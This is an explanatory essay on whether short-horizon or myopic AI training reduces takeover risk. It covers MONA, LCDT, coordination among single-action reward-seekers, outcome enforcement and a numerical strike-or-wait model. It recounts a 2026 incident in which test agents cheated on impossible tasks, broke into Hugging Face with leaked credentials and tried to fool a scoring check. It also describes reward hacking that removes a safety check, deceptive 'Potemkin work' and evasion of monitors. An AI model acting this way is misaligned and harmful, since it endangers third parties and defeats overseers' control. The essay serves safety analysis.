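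LCDT stands for "Lonely" causal decision theory. Before each choice, the agent takes its causal model of the world and cuts the last link on every path from its own choice to another agent's decision. Its own later decisions count as another agent's. It fills in these decisions with fixed guesses and plans as if nobody would react to what it does. It sees no point in fooling an overseer or rewriting itself, because it assumes that its choice won't change the overseer's decision or its own later ones. In the problem with the overseen and the unobserved step, it always defects, and the overseer catches it.

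The rule makes the agent much less useful. It can't ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to make a difference. The rule also works poorly with MONA. If a human rates the agent's actions, the agent assumes the rating doesn't depend on what it does, so every answer seems equally good. The post accepts these limits and proposes using such agents to imitate people or other systems, which doesn't require influencing anybody.

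The rule also has loopholes. It depends on the agent's model labelling people as agents, so an AI that modelled an overseer as a collection of cells might manipulate the overseer freely. The rule also allows long-term plans that work through objects. For example, the agent could start building a paperclip factory on the assumption that its later self will happen to continue. The post describes how an agent should decide, but not how to train a model to decide that way.

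### Single actions that pool their efforts

Coordination could also arise within one task. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research considers an AI that cares only about the return of its current action. He thinks MONA would favour this kind of AI over one that cares about the whole episode. Each action of such an AI is in effect a separate selfish agent, and none of the other actions is its "terminal ally", Mallen's term for one that works unconditionally for the same end.

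Mallen thinks this selfishness might make the AI safer without making it less useful. Taking over the world in a single action would be nearly impossible, and one action gives the AI little room to devise and carry out a bargain with itself at other actions. Once training had produced such an AI, developers could set MONA's approval close to zero on ordinary tasks and reward the AI only at the end. Every action would then have the same return, so the AI would work towards the same result in each one.

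This common interest lasts only as long as the developers control the reward. Suppose a series of myopic agents takes over the system that records rewards. The agents in control at the end can give high reward to any actions they choose. They have no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that made the takeover possible, so the earlier agents have no reason to help.

Decision theorists call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a ride when they reach town. The driver can tell that the man is selfish and will have no reason to pay once he is safe, so the driver leaves him there. In Mallen's case, an early action is in the driver's position, and the action that gains control of the rewards is in the hitchhiker's. In theory, RL selects for causal agents, which don't keep such promises once they are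 safe, so the early actions should refuse to help.

Mallen finds this only slightly reassuring, because keeping the deal would require almost no sacrifice. The hitchhiker has to hand over money that he could have spent, but an action in full control of the reward system only has to record high rewards for the others. A slight concern for them would be enough to motivate this, as would a general habit of honouring very good deals when doing so means giving up almost nothing.

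The early actions would need little trust to join a takeover if the AI valued very large rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that an action can earn 1 by working honestly, or join a takeover that has a one in ten chance of success and earns nothing if it fails. If success could bring it a reward of 1,000, joining is worthwhile as soon as the AI thinks repayment is more than 1% likely. But if the AI values a reward of 1,000 no more than a reward of 1, joining is never worthwhile, even if repayment is certain. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the AI wants rewards far larger than those it received in training. Mallen mentions one reason it might not, which is that common training algorithms limit how much a single update can change an action's probability, so beyond some point a higher return brings no further reinforcement. An AI trained this way might care about return only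 up to a limit, though he thinks it might equally come to care about keeping its influence over future behaviour.

Even if the agents taking the early actions expect repayment, they may face a free-rider problem, in which each prefers to leave the risk to others. Suppose 100 agents could each add half a percentage point to the chance of success by helping. Success brings every agent an extra reward of 2, and helping carries a 2% risk of getting caught and losing 1. Helping raises an agent's own expected reward by 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 but lowers it by 0.02, so each agent holds back. Yet if all 100 helped, the chance of success would be 50% and each would gain 0.98 on average.

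The actions in control at the end could reduce the temptation to hold back by rewarding only the actions that helped. In the example, an action would then gain by helping if it expected at least two others to help. Mallen expects their judgements of who contributed to be quite flawed, so some of the temptation would remain. The reasoning from the button game could remove it altogether. The actions all come from the same model, and one that expected the other 99 to decide as it did would help, because it would gain 0.98 by helping and nothing by holding back.

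Mallen thinks such an AI could quite plausibly coordinate a takeover, but its actions would have to solve several difficult cooperation problems. In his later essay on fitness-seeking AIs, he says that if selfish units need to pool their efforts, they are likely to find a way. A rare copy with larger ambitions might help by promising the others reward for their assistance. Because the reward would take so few resources to provide, the others would have reason to believe the promise as soon as a takeover looked achievable.

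There is little direct evidence for these arguments about capable agents. The closest experiment on language models is an auction test that the MONA researchers abandoned, in which cooperation didn't last. The models were weaker than present ones, and the researchers expected cooperation to come from ordinary RL, not from myopic training. The result shows at most that a profitable bargain can be hard to keep.

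How much an AI can think about its other actions also depends on the size of a step. It has no room to do so in an action that consists of a single word, although it could rely on habits it had already learned, but it has plenty in an action that includes hours of reasoning. Even when actions have different returns, they don't always conflict, because under a constant discount rate later actions make the same trade-offs as earlier ones.

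Finally, whoever ends up in power could reward the AIs that helped using few resources, and an AI might anticipate this without receiving any message. A strictly myopic AI would not care about a reward that arrives years later, but it might suspect that a future AI that has taken over is already simulating it and will reward it immediately for helping with a takeover. If the AI loses 1 unit of reward by helping when the suspicion is wrong and gains 10 when it is right, it will help once it gives the suspicion a probability above 1 in 11.

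Mallen calls this speculative, and the AI would have to guess what the simulator wants. He suggests training AIs to respond only to incentives their developers provide. But a simulator may want the AI to behave well during training so that it reaches a position where it can help. An AI acting on that belief would earn the same rewards as one that had never considered it, so training would not correct this behavior.

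## A reward-seeker with one action or one long task: harm within a short horizon

An AI doesn't need to bargain with its other selves if it can do enough damage before its own reward arrives. How much it can do depends on which actions share that reward. Mallen's single-action AI can use only its current action, while a reward-seeker can use the whole episode, which can last much longer.

### How much fits into an episode

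Suppose the warehouse AI could guarantee itself a perfect score by seizing the computer that records its scores and keeping people away from it until the score counts.

| What the AI cares about | Example | Time in which to take control |
|---|---|---|
| Return on one action | One instruction to a packing robot | A single move |
| Reward on a short episode | A stock check | An hour |
| Reward on a whole deployment | Running the warehouse | A year or more |

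A takeover in one action is nearly impossible. A step ends when the environment responds, so the AI would have to plan the whole attack without seeing how any part of it went. In a short episode, the AI can try something, look at the result and try again, but it has to succeed before the reward arrives. Mallen gives the example of an AI that gets its reward after building one practice task for training other AIs. That AI is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity irreversibly in that time. If the AI treats its whole deployment as one episode, it can spend months gaining access and still collect the reward, so a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to score well.

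Smaller harms take less time than a permanent seizure of power. A reward-seeking AI doing an hour's stock check only has to control the computer that scores it for that hour, and it loses no reward if engineers take the computer back the next morning. A short episode therefore makes a permanent seizure of power less likely but leaves room for sabotage, theft and tampering.

Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one, so an episode can be shorter or longer than a conversation. If developers reward an AI for a stock check and then separately for admitting its mistakes in the same conversation, that conversation contains two episodes. If they give a single reward for a reorganization that took 50 conversations, all 50 belong to one episode.

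The AI may receive no reward once it is in use. Mallen thinks a reward-seeker might then act as though it were still in training and imagine the most likely way that could be true, based on the training it remembers. Safety then depends on how long the AI believes its episode is. An AI trained only on hour-long tasks has less reason to imagine a year-long episode than one trained on long projects with a single score at the end.

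Developers also choose how large a task to give an AI. In his later essay for Redwood Research, Mallen contrasts telling one AI to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with giving many AIs separate small jobs, such as making one part of training more efficient on a limited budget. Attacking the developers is a less promising way to succeed at a small job. But the separate AIs cooperate less well, much as departments in a bureaucracy get in each other's way, and companies may not accept this drawback until they have seen serious misconduct.

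Separate rewards also make it safer to have one copy of an AI monitor another. A monitor that cares only about its own reward gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misconduct, and risks a low score if it does. Mallen expects this to work until the misconduct becomes so subtle that developers wouldn't recognize it even after careful inspection, because the monitor would then expect no reward for reporting it. The monitored copy might also trick the monitor, or persuade it that it will be rewarded for staying silent.

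### How small a step has to be

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacks, so Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps safely smaller than the smallest one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They also advise keeping each step small enough to evaluate accurately. Developers have to meet both conditions because a step can meet one and fail the other. For example, a one-line command that takes seconds to read may delete every customer record, while a harmless 500-page report may be too long to judge.

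Suppose a MONA agent maintains the software for the warehouse's conveyor belts, and each step is a complete software update. The agent earns 1 point for each of ten speed tests the update passes. The overseer then looks through the update and gives up to 10 more points for how useful it seems, or takes away up to 10 if it seems harmful.

| Update | Speed tests passed | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
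| Better routing of parcels | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Better routing, with the check for people on the belt removed | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| The same update, if the overseer notices the missing check | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The belt runs faster if the agent deletes the code that pauses it to check for people. If the overseer misses that deletion among several hundred changed lines, this dangerous update earns 16 points and the safe one earns 12, so MONA trains the agent to remove the check, as ordinary RL would.

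Now suppose that each step changes a single file, and that the speed tests run in a later step. The overseer sees the deletion by itself, which makes it much harder to miss. Even if the overseer doesn't understand the deletion and gives it 0, the agent no longer gains from it, because the points for speed arrive in a step that doesn't count towards it. Smaller steps turn a single-step reward hack into a multi-step one, which is the kind MONA can prevent. The overseer still needs to be careful, because the agent could describe the deletion as tidying up and win a little approval for it.

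The safe step size shrinks as agents improve. Suppose a break-in would take a skilled person eight hours. An agent that works at the same speed can't complete it in a one-hour step. An agent ten times as fast needs 48 minutes, so an hour is no longer safe, and one a hundred times as fast needs less than five minutes. A more capable agent may also find a shorter route that everyone had overlooked, or write a harmful step that looks better to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a weak agent could safely take long steps, but that the rule may severely constrain a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how severely.

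Shorter steps make more work for the overseer. An eight-hour job needs eight ratings if each step lasts an hour, and 96 if each lasts five minutes. The overseer also has to judge the long-run value of smaller pieces of work. Developers can allow longer steps by limiting what the agent can do in each one, for instance by preventing a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files. Farquhar and colleagues note that such limits work only where developers know which actions are dangerous and the agent has few other ways to get the same result.

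An AI can cause harm without attempting a takeover or planning beyond its current task. Suppose developers ask an AI whether its successor is safe to release, and it writes a polished report that skips the checks nobody will repeat. The report earns high approval, and the developers release a dangerous system. Mallen calls this kind of output "Potemkin work", after the villages that were only façades. He thinks it may be the greatest drawback of AIs that try to do well only where someone might check. Developers can quickly test whether a new AI is more capable, but research on safety and strategy is much harder to verify, so poor work there can create false confidence.

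### Hundreds of agents and a test they couldn't pass

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published that August, describe the case in detail. METR evaluates AI systems, and one of its three investigators came from Redwood Research.

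OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

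Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started leaving messages for others in a shared system for distributing software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They hacked into outside services, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator access to one group of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

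Within four hours, the agents had already found a way to cheat by producing the hidden data for any task without solving it, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scoring program would inspect the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive the program. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack on Hugging Face was to find out how the scoring worked. An earlier account in Fortune (2026) said the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. METR's conclusion rests on stronger evidence, because the investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Some agents hoped to find solutions, but many were already sure that their task had none.

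OpenAI had never installed the check that the agents anticipated. METR believes the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the data they already had.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while the technical report calls them a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can pursue a passing score in ways that defeat the test's purpose. METR found that the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway.

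### What the incident shows about short horizons

The incident shows how much an agent can now do within one task. Many of the agents ran for several days, and METR reports that the record of a single run was often many millions of tokens long. Each run was a test rather than a training episode, but it resembled one long episode with a score at the end. The aim of passing the test was enough to give any of the agents a reason to join in.

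It is much weaker evidence about what a single agent could do. METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones alone. The work also continued beyond individual runs. The agent that had started the message board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent later directed hundreds of others. Limiting the length of a task is therefore a poor safeguard if agents can leave their work for others to continue.

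Some of the steps were very short. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users on the public internet and posted them for the other agents. A message of a few lines would fit within almost any limit on step length, yet this one gave the other agents a way into another company's systems. Developers who set the size of a step have to consider what an agent can reach in that step as well as how long it takes.

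MONA might have discouraged some of this behaviour earlier. In May, an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed for its task, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. If another agent had uploaded the file and the task had succeeded, ordinary RL would have given the note some of the credit. Under MONA, the note's reward would have depended only on the overseer's approval, which it might well have received, since asking for a missing file looks harmless. OpenAI says the agents that built the July message board had trained while agents could use the earlier one, though this doesn't prove that rewards taught them to use it.

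The agents' motives are also less clear than a reward-seeking explanation suggests. An AI that cared only about its own score would not risk it for others, yet some agents did. Several that were close to finishing set up programs to report on the scoring after they had stopped. A fault in these programs could have made the agents fail, and they would never see the results. One agent described this in its reasoning as altruistic. Other agents had less to lose, and recruiters looked for those that had almost used up their budgets or that expected to fail because the record of their work already showed the cheat.

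The agent that first proposed these programs eventually removed its own. It estimated the risk of spoiling its result at above 10%, perhaps above 20%, and thought the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases. This is how a reward-seeker would reason, but METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher who spoke to the investigators suggested that training in teamwork might explain this cooperation.

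The two reports don't show whether the agents were short-sighted in any of the word's three senses. The first concerns the optimization horizon, or how far ahead training counted rewards. Readers can't tell this because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some information about the main model's training from METR's report. The second concerns the agents' own aims. Spending days trying to pass one test would be natural for an AI that cares only about its current episode, but also for one that has learned never to give up, or one with longer-term aims that needs to pass. The third concerns the agents' prospects. They knew their budgets would run out, and some took more risks near the end, but nothing shows that they had long-term goals they feared losing.

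METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Taking control to secure a modest reward

The agents at Hugging Face sought information about a test. A much more capable reward-seeker might take control of the scoring and of anyone who could interfere with it. Mallen calls this "outcome enforcement" and credits Ajeya Cotra with an earlier version of the argument.

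Suppose an AI wants full marks on its present task and nothing else. If it cooperates with its developers, it expects to get them with probability c. If it tries to take control, it expects to get them with probability s, and a failed attempt earns nothing. It will then take control whenever

s > c

A weak AI might have a 90% chance of full marks if it cooperates and a 1% chance if it rebels, so it cooperates. If greater ability raises its chance of a successful rebellion to 95%, it rebels for a gain of 5 percentage points. An AI that gives no weight to the people it harms can make this choice without wanting power or anything else large.

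The natural reply is that developers could easily give such an AI what it wants, since full marks require almost no resources, and so bring c close to 1. In the example, raising c from 90% to 99% would make cooperation the better choice again. Mallen accepts that this is an advantage over an AI whose aims require all the world's resources, and he shares some of the doubt that such a modest goal could lead directly to taking over the world.

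But the reply works only if the AI believes it will get what it wants. Mallen imagines unpredictable developers who are fighting over who will control advanced AI. An AI might reasonably trust its own control more than their promises, particularly if it cares about its success over years and expects them to build more powerful systems in the meantime. The Hugging Face agents illustrate the problem on a small scale. Once they had the hidden data, passing was almost certain, but they thought it was unlikely and kept attacking. Satisfying them would have required only some undeserved marks, which OpenAI would not have wanted to give, and the agents still wouldn't have known that the marks were available.

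How much control the AI needs depends on when its reward arrives. The stock-checking AI had to hold one computer for an hour. An AI whose reward is a year away has to stop its developers from interfering for that whole year, which is long enough for them to cut the power, call in the police or train a rival. A longer episode therefore gives an AI more time to take control and a reason to take more of it.

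Earlier AIs may already have done much of what a takeover requires. If they have filled a company with projects that look sound but aren't, the developers may no longer know what is happening there. Mallen suggests that taking control might then require little more than steering the company in a direction its developers wouldn't want. A takeover that would once have taken a year might fit into a much shorter episode, so developers can't judge what is safe by looking only at an AI's ability.

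A less capable AI might begin with something smaller, such as secretly running a copy of itself on the company's computers to explore unmonitored. Mallen worries that this could grow into an ambitious attack even if the AI's original aim was modest. Long unsupervised reasoning may lead the AI to unpredictable conclusions, and an AI that has already broken the rules has a reason to stop people finding out.

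Mallen doubts that AIs capable of taking over would still be simple reward-seekers, because competition and reflection may both favour more ambitious aims. But if an AI still cares mainly about its score when it could easily seize control, he thinks there is a high risk that it will. Shortening the AI's horizon doesn't change this reasoning, but it reduces s because the AI has less time to succeed. If the AI cares about only one action and can't rely on help from its other actions, s stays close to zero as long as no single action can capture the reward.

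## An AI that must strike now or wait: when impatience leads to takeover attempts

Mallen's test for outcome enforcement compares rebelling now with cooperating now. An AI could also cooperate now and rebel later, when it is stronger. It might decide against waiting because it cares little about the distant future, or because it expects to lose the chance to rebel.

### Why a patient AI might hurry

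An AI with long-term goals may rush to take over because it could soon be retrained or replaced, and behaving well in training might not protect its goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers an AI that wants to make paperclips and earns high reward only so that it can escape later and make them. An AI that wanted to make staples would behave the same way in training, so training could turn the first AI into the second. For the AI that wants paperclips, this could be almost as bad as being deleted.

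The AI might tolerate a smaller change to its goals. If training changed the AI's goal to making only blue paperclips, it would have to spend some resources on paint, but it would still make paperclips. But small changes can add up, and each one may leave the AI less opposed to the next. An AI that foresees this has a reason to act before the changes begin.

Whether a model has reason to wait depends on whether its goals will survive, even if the model itself does not. Carlsmith imagines a company that trains a new model every year, where only the third will be able to escape. The first model can keep its goals through its own training by behaving well, but this helps it only if the third model shares them. If the company uses the first model to help train its successors, it might be able to pass on its goals, but it would need to know how to shape theirs and do so while people monitored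 its work. Alternatively, similar training might give all three models similar goals without any interference. The first model could then accept being replaced, and might hide a security flaw in its code for the third to use.

Rivals can also shorten the time an AI has to act. Carlsmith describes an AI at a second-tier company that expects a general uprising of AIs within a few years. Even if its goals last until then, so many AIs with different aims may be competing for power that it gets little or none. He offers this as a reason why hiding and waiting might not benefit the AI. It also gives an AI that already has some chance of success a reason to act before the competition arrives.

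### Bargains, small gains and bad arithmetic

An AI that fears losing its chance has options besides attempting a takeover or waiting. It could offer people something they want in return for something it wants, or ask for legal rights and use them. It could also publish arguments for its goals, which people might still find persuasive after its developers had deleted it. For an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined, any of these may serve its goals better than a doomed attack. They are also safer for people, because the AI has to admit that its goals differ from theirs. But if developers respond to that admission by retraining the AI, it loses whatever time it had left to pursue those goals, so trade is an alternative to attacking only if the AI has reason to expect a deal.

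The AI might also take what it can get immediately. An AI that wants to create an odd kind of data structure could create it during training, get caught, and let training change its goals. This is misbehaviour, but it isn't an attempt to seize power. Whether the AI finds this option tempting depends on how ambitious it is. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that wants at least one paperclip to exist with one that wants as many as possible. If each can make a dozen paperclips today, the modest AI would gain little from a takeover beyond some spare paperclips. The ambitious AI might expect a takeover to bring it 10⁷⁰ paperclips, in which case even a tiny chance of success outweighs the dozen.

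Early systems may also be bad at calculating the best time to strike. The least capable AI that could attempt a takeover might have many of the lapses of present language models. Some such AIs would then attack too soon, and others would wait too long. But an AI with a real chance of disempowering humanity, say above 5%, would presumably have to be good at reasoning about the world. That skill might not extend to reasoning about its own future goals, which training has given it little practice in. So the calculation shows what an AI has an incentive to do, but it may not predict what the first AIs to face the choice would do.

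### A strike-or-wait model

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers. An AI can strike now, or cooperate for three years and then strike. Winning is worth 1 to it and failing is worth 0. The other quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a strike now succeeds | 0.3 |
| q | Chance that a strike in three years succeeds | 0.9 |
| s | Chance that the AI's goals survive the three years | 0.5 |
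| c | Value of cooperating now, which a strike forfeits | 0.1 |
| δ (delta) | Discount factor for one year of delay | varies |

(Here s no longer stands for the odds of a takeover, as it did in Mallen's comparison.) The AI receives the spoils of a successful strike one year later. Striking now is therefore worth

pδ = 0.3δ

and cooperating first is worth

c + sqδ⁴ = 0.1 + 0.45δ⁴

The fourth power comes from three years of waiting and one more year before the spoils arrive.

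| Yearly discount factor | Strike now | Cooperate first | Better choice today | Lowest present odds at which it would strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.550 | Cooperate | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.395 | Cooperate | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.158 | Strike | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.104 | Cooperate | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.100 | Cooperate | Never |

An AI that doesn't discount the future cooperates because it expects much better odds later. At a discount factor of 0.6, a win four years away counts for only 13% of its value, while a win next year still counts for 60%, so the AI strikes now instead of waiting for better odds. At 0.3, even a win next year counts for only 30%, and the AI prefers the small benefit of cooperating today. The AI strikes at every discount factor between about 0.36 and 0.71, so moderate impatience is more likely to produce an immediate attack than either patience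 or extreme myopia.

The patient AI and the very impatient one both cooperate today, but for different reasons. For the patient AI, 0.45 of the 0.55 comes from the takeover it plans. For the AI with a discount factor of 0.3, the later takeover adds less than 0.004, so it isn't cooperating in order to take over later. It is still unsafe, because it would strike if its present odds rose above 35%, while the patient AI would hold out for 55%. Only an AI with a discount factor of 0.1 or below would never strike in this model, because it values even a certain victory next year no more than cooperating today.

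### What the result depends on

Changing the value of cooperation or the chance that the AI's goals survive has a large effect on which AIs strike.

| Change to the model | Discount factors at which the AI strikes |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.36 to 0.71 |
| Goals very likely to be lost (s = 0.2) | About 0.34 to 1 |
| Goals certain to survive (s = 1) | None |
| Cooperation worth nothing (c = 0) | Everything below about 0.87 |
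| Cooperation worth half as much (c = 0.05) | About 0.17 to 0.81 |
| Cooperation worth half as much again (c = 0.15) | None |

The second row shows a patient AI that still has reason to hurry. When s is 0.2, an AI that doesn't discount at all values striking at 0.30 and cooperating first at 0.28. Striking becomes the better option when the chance that the AI's goals survive three years falls below about 22%, which is equivalent to a 39% risk each year that retraining or replacement destroys them.

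A risk of replacement and a dislike of delay both make waiting less valuable to an AI, but only the dislike of delay also makes a successful strike less valuable. Extreme impatience can therefore make an AI harmless, but a high risk of replacement can't. If an AI is certain to lose its goals within three years, striking now is worth 0.3 to it and not striking is worth 0.1, so it strikes. To prevent this, developers have to lower the risk of replacement or offer the AI an alternative worth more than 0.1.

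Stronger security in the future can have the same effect as replacement. If the AI learns that new defences will cut its later odds of success from 90% to below 40%, it prefers to strike now, even without discounting. Developers who announce such defences years before installing them may therefore provoke the attack they want to prevent. Improving today's defences doesn't carry this risk, because it makes an immediate strike less likely to succeed.

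When the value of cooperating, c, is 0.1, no AI in the model would attempt a takeover with less than about a 26% chance of success. If c is only 0.01, an AI with a discount factor of 0.3 would attempt one with a 5% chance. Attempts with so little chance of success come from AIs that gain almost nothing by cooperating. Ambitious AIs are in this position because anything developers would willingly give them is tiny compared with what they could win by taking over.

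Impatience also protects people only while an AI would have to wait a long time to benefit from a takeover. Suppose it could enjoy the benefits a month after winning instead of a year. At a discount factor of 0.3, striking would then be worth about 0.27 and cooperating first about 0.11, so the AI would strike. Carlsmith observes that fast AI progress could shorten the time an AI needs to wait for a chance to escape or take over. The same progress might also shorten the time it needs to use what it has won.

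With a fixed horizon, the AI counts everything within the horizon in full and ignores everything beyond it. This gives a clearer result than a discount factor.

| Horizon | Strike now | Cooperate first | Better choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0 | 0.10 | Cooperate |
| Two years | 0.30 | 0.10 | Strike |
| Five years | 0.30 | 0.55 | Cooperate |

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year. It has no motive to scheme for a takeover, however good its odds, because, Carlsmith writes, "It's not patient enough." This is the strongest case for myopic training, since an AI that cares only about an hour-long task has a horizon far shorter than that delay. But the horizon has to stay shorter than the delay. If developers lengthen it from six months to two years to make the AI more useful, or if the delay shrinks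 below six months, the AI gains a reason to strike immediately.

Discussions of misaligned AI often assume a longer-term goal, held by an AI that doesn't care when something happens and would give up a great deal to control distant galaxies in millions of years. Carlsmith finds the arguments for expecting this fairly weak. A company may well train an AI to increase its profits over a year, but that is different from training it to increase them over all time. If he is right, developers could have commercial reasons to create AIs with intermediate time horizons, for which a takeover would bring benefits soon enough to matter but waiting for better odds would not be worthwhile.

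The advantage of striking in the model never exceeds 0.024, so a slight dislike of failure can remove it. The model values failure at 0, the same as getting nothing. At a discount factor of 0.6, the AI would cooperate if failure were worth −0.04 instead. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues more generally that once an AI's odds of success are well below 100%, its decision depends on how bad failure would be for it and on its best peaceful alternative.

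### Whether an early attempt is more dangerous

An AI that is more likely to attack today can be less dangerous overall. In the model, an AI that strikes now succeeds 30% of the time. An AI that waits succeeds 45% of the time, because its goals have a 50% chance of surviving and, if they do, it succeeds 90% of the time. The 70% of early strikes that fail also reveal that something is wrong, whereas a patient AI may give no warning.

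Two considerations pull the other way. With a patient AI, developers have three years in which they might discover its aims, improve their defences or learn to train a better one. If they use that time to bring the 45% below 30%, the patient AI becomes the less dangerous of the two. And a failed strike helps only if people respond to it. Suppose they change nothing, and another AI of the same kind tries again at the same odds. The chance that one of the two attempts succeeds is

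0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

which is worse than the 45% for the patient AI. If the first failure leads to changes that cut the next AI's odds to 10%, the total is 37%. Moderate impatience is better than patience in this comparison as long as the warning brings the second attempt's odds below about 21%.

These figures count only takeovers, but a failed attempt could still do serious damage, for instance if the AI disabled a hospital network while trying to hide in it. The comparison also assumes a single patient AI with a single plan. It is a reason to value early warnings, but it doesn't justify making an AI impatient on purpose.

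### What developers would do with a warning

Short-sighted AIs should give plenty of smaller warnings before they can attempt a takeover. In his essay for Redwood Research on AIs that seek high scores, Mallen gives two reasons. Such an AI can't wait until humans have put it in charge of everything, because it can only get what it wants on the present task. It also may not care that someone will catch it later. Developers might see it cheat in ways no earlier model had tried, or make a brazen attempt to rescue a failing task. It might also admit what it wants if they offered a reward for confessing.

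Mallen doubts that this will be enough. The misconduct might never be serious enough to make companies stop and find out how to avoid it, so they could keep building stronger systems while knowing that the current ones are probably misaligned. Developers may also be unable to identify the motive, because a patient AI pretending to care only about its score would produce some of the same evidence.

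Penalizing an AI for a failed takeover attempt is the most obvious response, but it may make the next attempt harder to detect. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a powerful AI, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. She expects that if Alex tried to seize control and people stopped it, Magma would give it a large negative reward. She thinks this would probably make Alex "more patient and calculating" and hide further warning signs.

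The strike-or-wait model gives a reason to agree. Suppose training teaches an AI that doesn't discount to treat a failed attempt as worth −0.5 instead of 0. A strike at 30% odds is then worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05

so the AI won't make one. A strike at 90% odds is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85

which is hardly less than before. The penalty stops the attempts that would probably have failed and leaves the ones that would probably succeed. This would look like progress, since the developers would see the attempts cease.

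Cotra's story assumes that Magma races to train the most powerful AI it can and takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She chose these assumptions to show what would happen without further effort, and did not claim that they were true. A more careful company could stop using the model and examine how its training led to the attempt. It could also test later models on opportunities with high odds of success, where the penalty has little effect. How useful an early failure is therefore depends on whether the company treats it as evidence about its methods or just trains the behavior away.

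### Giving the AI what it wants

In the model, raising the value of cooperation from 0.10 to 0.125 stops every strike. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes making cooperation more valuable to AIs whose unintended wants are easy to meet. Its main example is an AI that wants high scores. Developers would give it nearly the highest score on each task as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. The essay compares this to how societies deal with hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so most stable societies try to make sure people can feed themselves honestly.

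Developers would first have to find out what the AI wants and how much of it is enough. The proposal is to offer the AI a series of real choices. In each one, it can have some guaranteed payment, or a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and otherwise a neutral result, such as an average score. The developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. They then give it that payment for ordinary work. If the AI wants nothing else, it should attempt a takeover only when

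chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that the developers will pay

An AI that is 90% confident the developers will pay it would need about an 89% chance of success to attempt a takeover. In the strike-or-wait model, where the chance of success is 30%, it would cooperate unless its confidence that they will pay fell to about 30%.

This remedy suits an impatient AI particularly well because the payment comes at the end of each task, while the AI still cares about it. With an annual discount factor of 0.6, an AI would value a payment due in four years at only 13% of its full amount. An AI that cares only about its present task would place no value on it.

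Redwood Research identifies three ways the arrangement could fail. One is that the AI might be overconfident about its chance of taking over. Offering it lotteries wouldn't reveal this, because an AI may handle stated odds sensibly and still misjudge its own abilities. Another is that the AI might doubt that developers will pay. Developers control much of what an AI sees and can alter what it believes, so it has reason to distrust even its memory of past payments. A record of paying as promised would help, including during the experiments.

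The AI may also have wants that take a lot to satisfy, which is the most serious of the three problems. Suppose its motives are 90% a wish for high scores and 10% a wish for power. Once it has its high scores, its choices depend mostly on the wish for power. It would still want to avoid losing those scores, which makes it more cautious than an AI that wanted only power. But in the model, giving an ambitious AI high scores barely raises c, because they are worth so little to it compared with winning. According to the essay, this would in some circumstances be a decisive reason not to reward the AI this way.

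Finding out what an AI wants may be hard even when it wants little. The essay's author gave a draft of the proposal to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and offered it a choice between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model reluctantly chose the donation in one of two tries and refused to choose in the other. It generally denied having preferences of its own. Two conversations are too few to tell whether this was true, and the draft may have made the model reluctant to admit to anything that sounded like reward-seeking.

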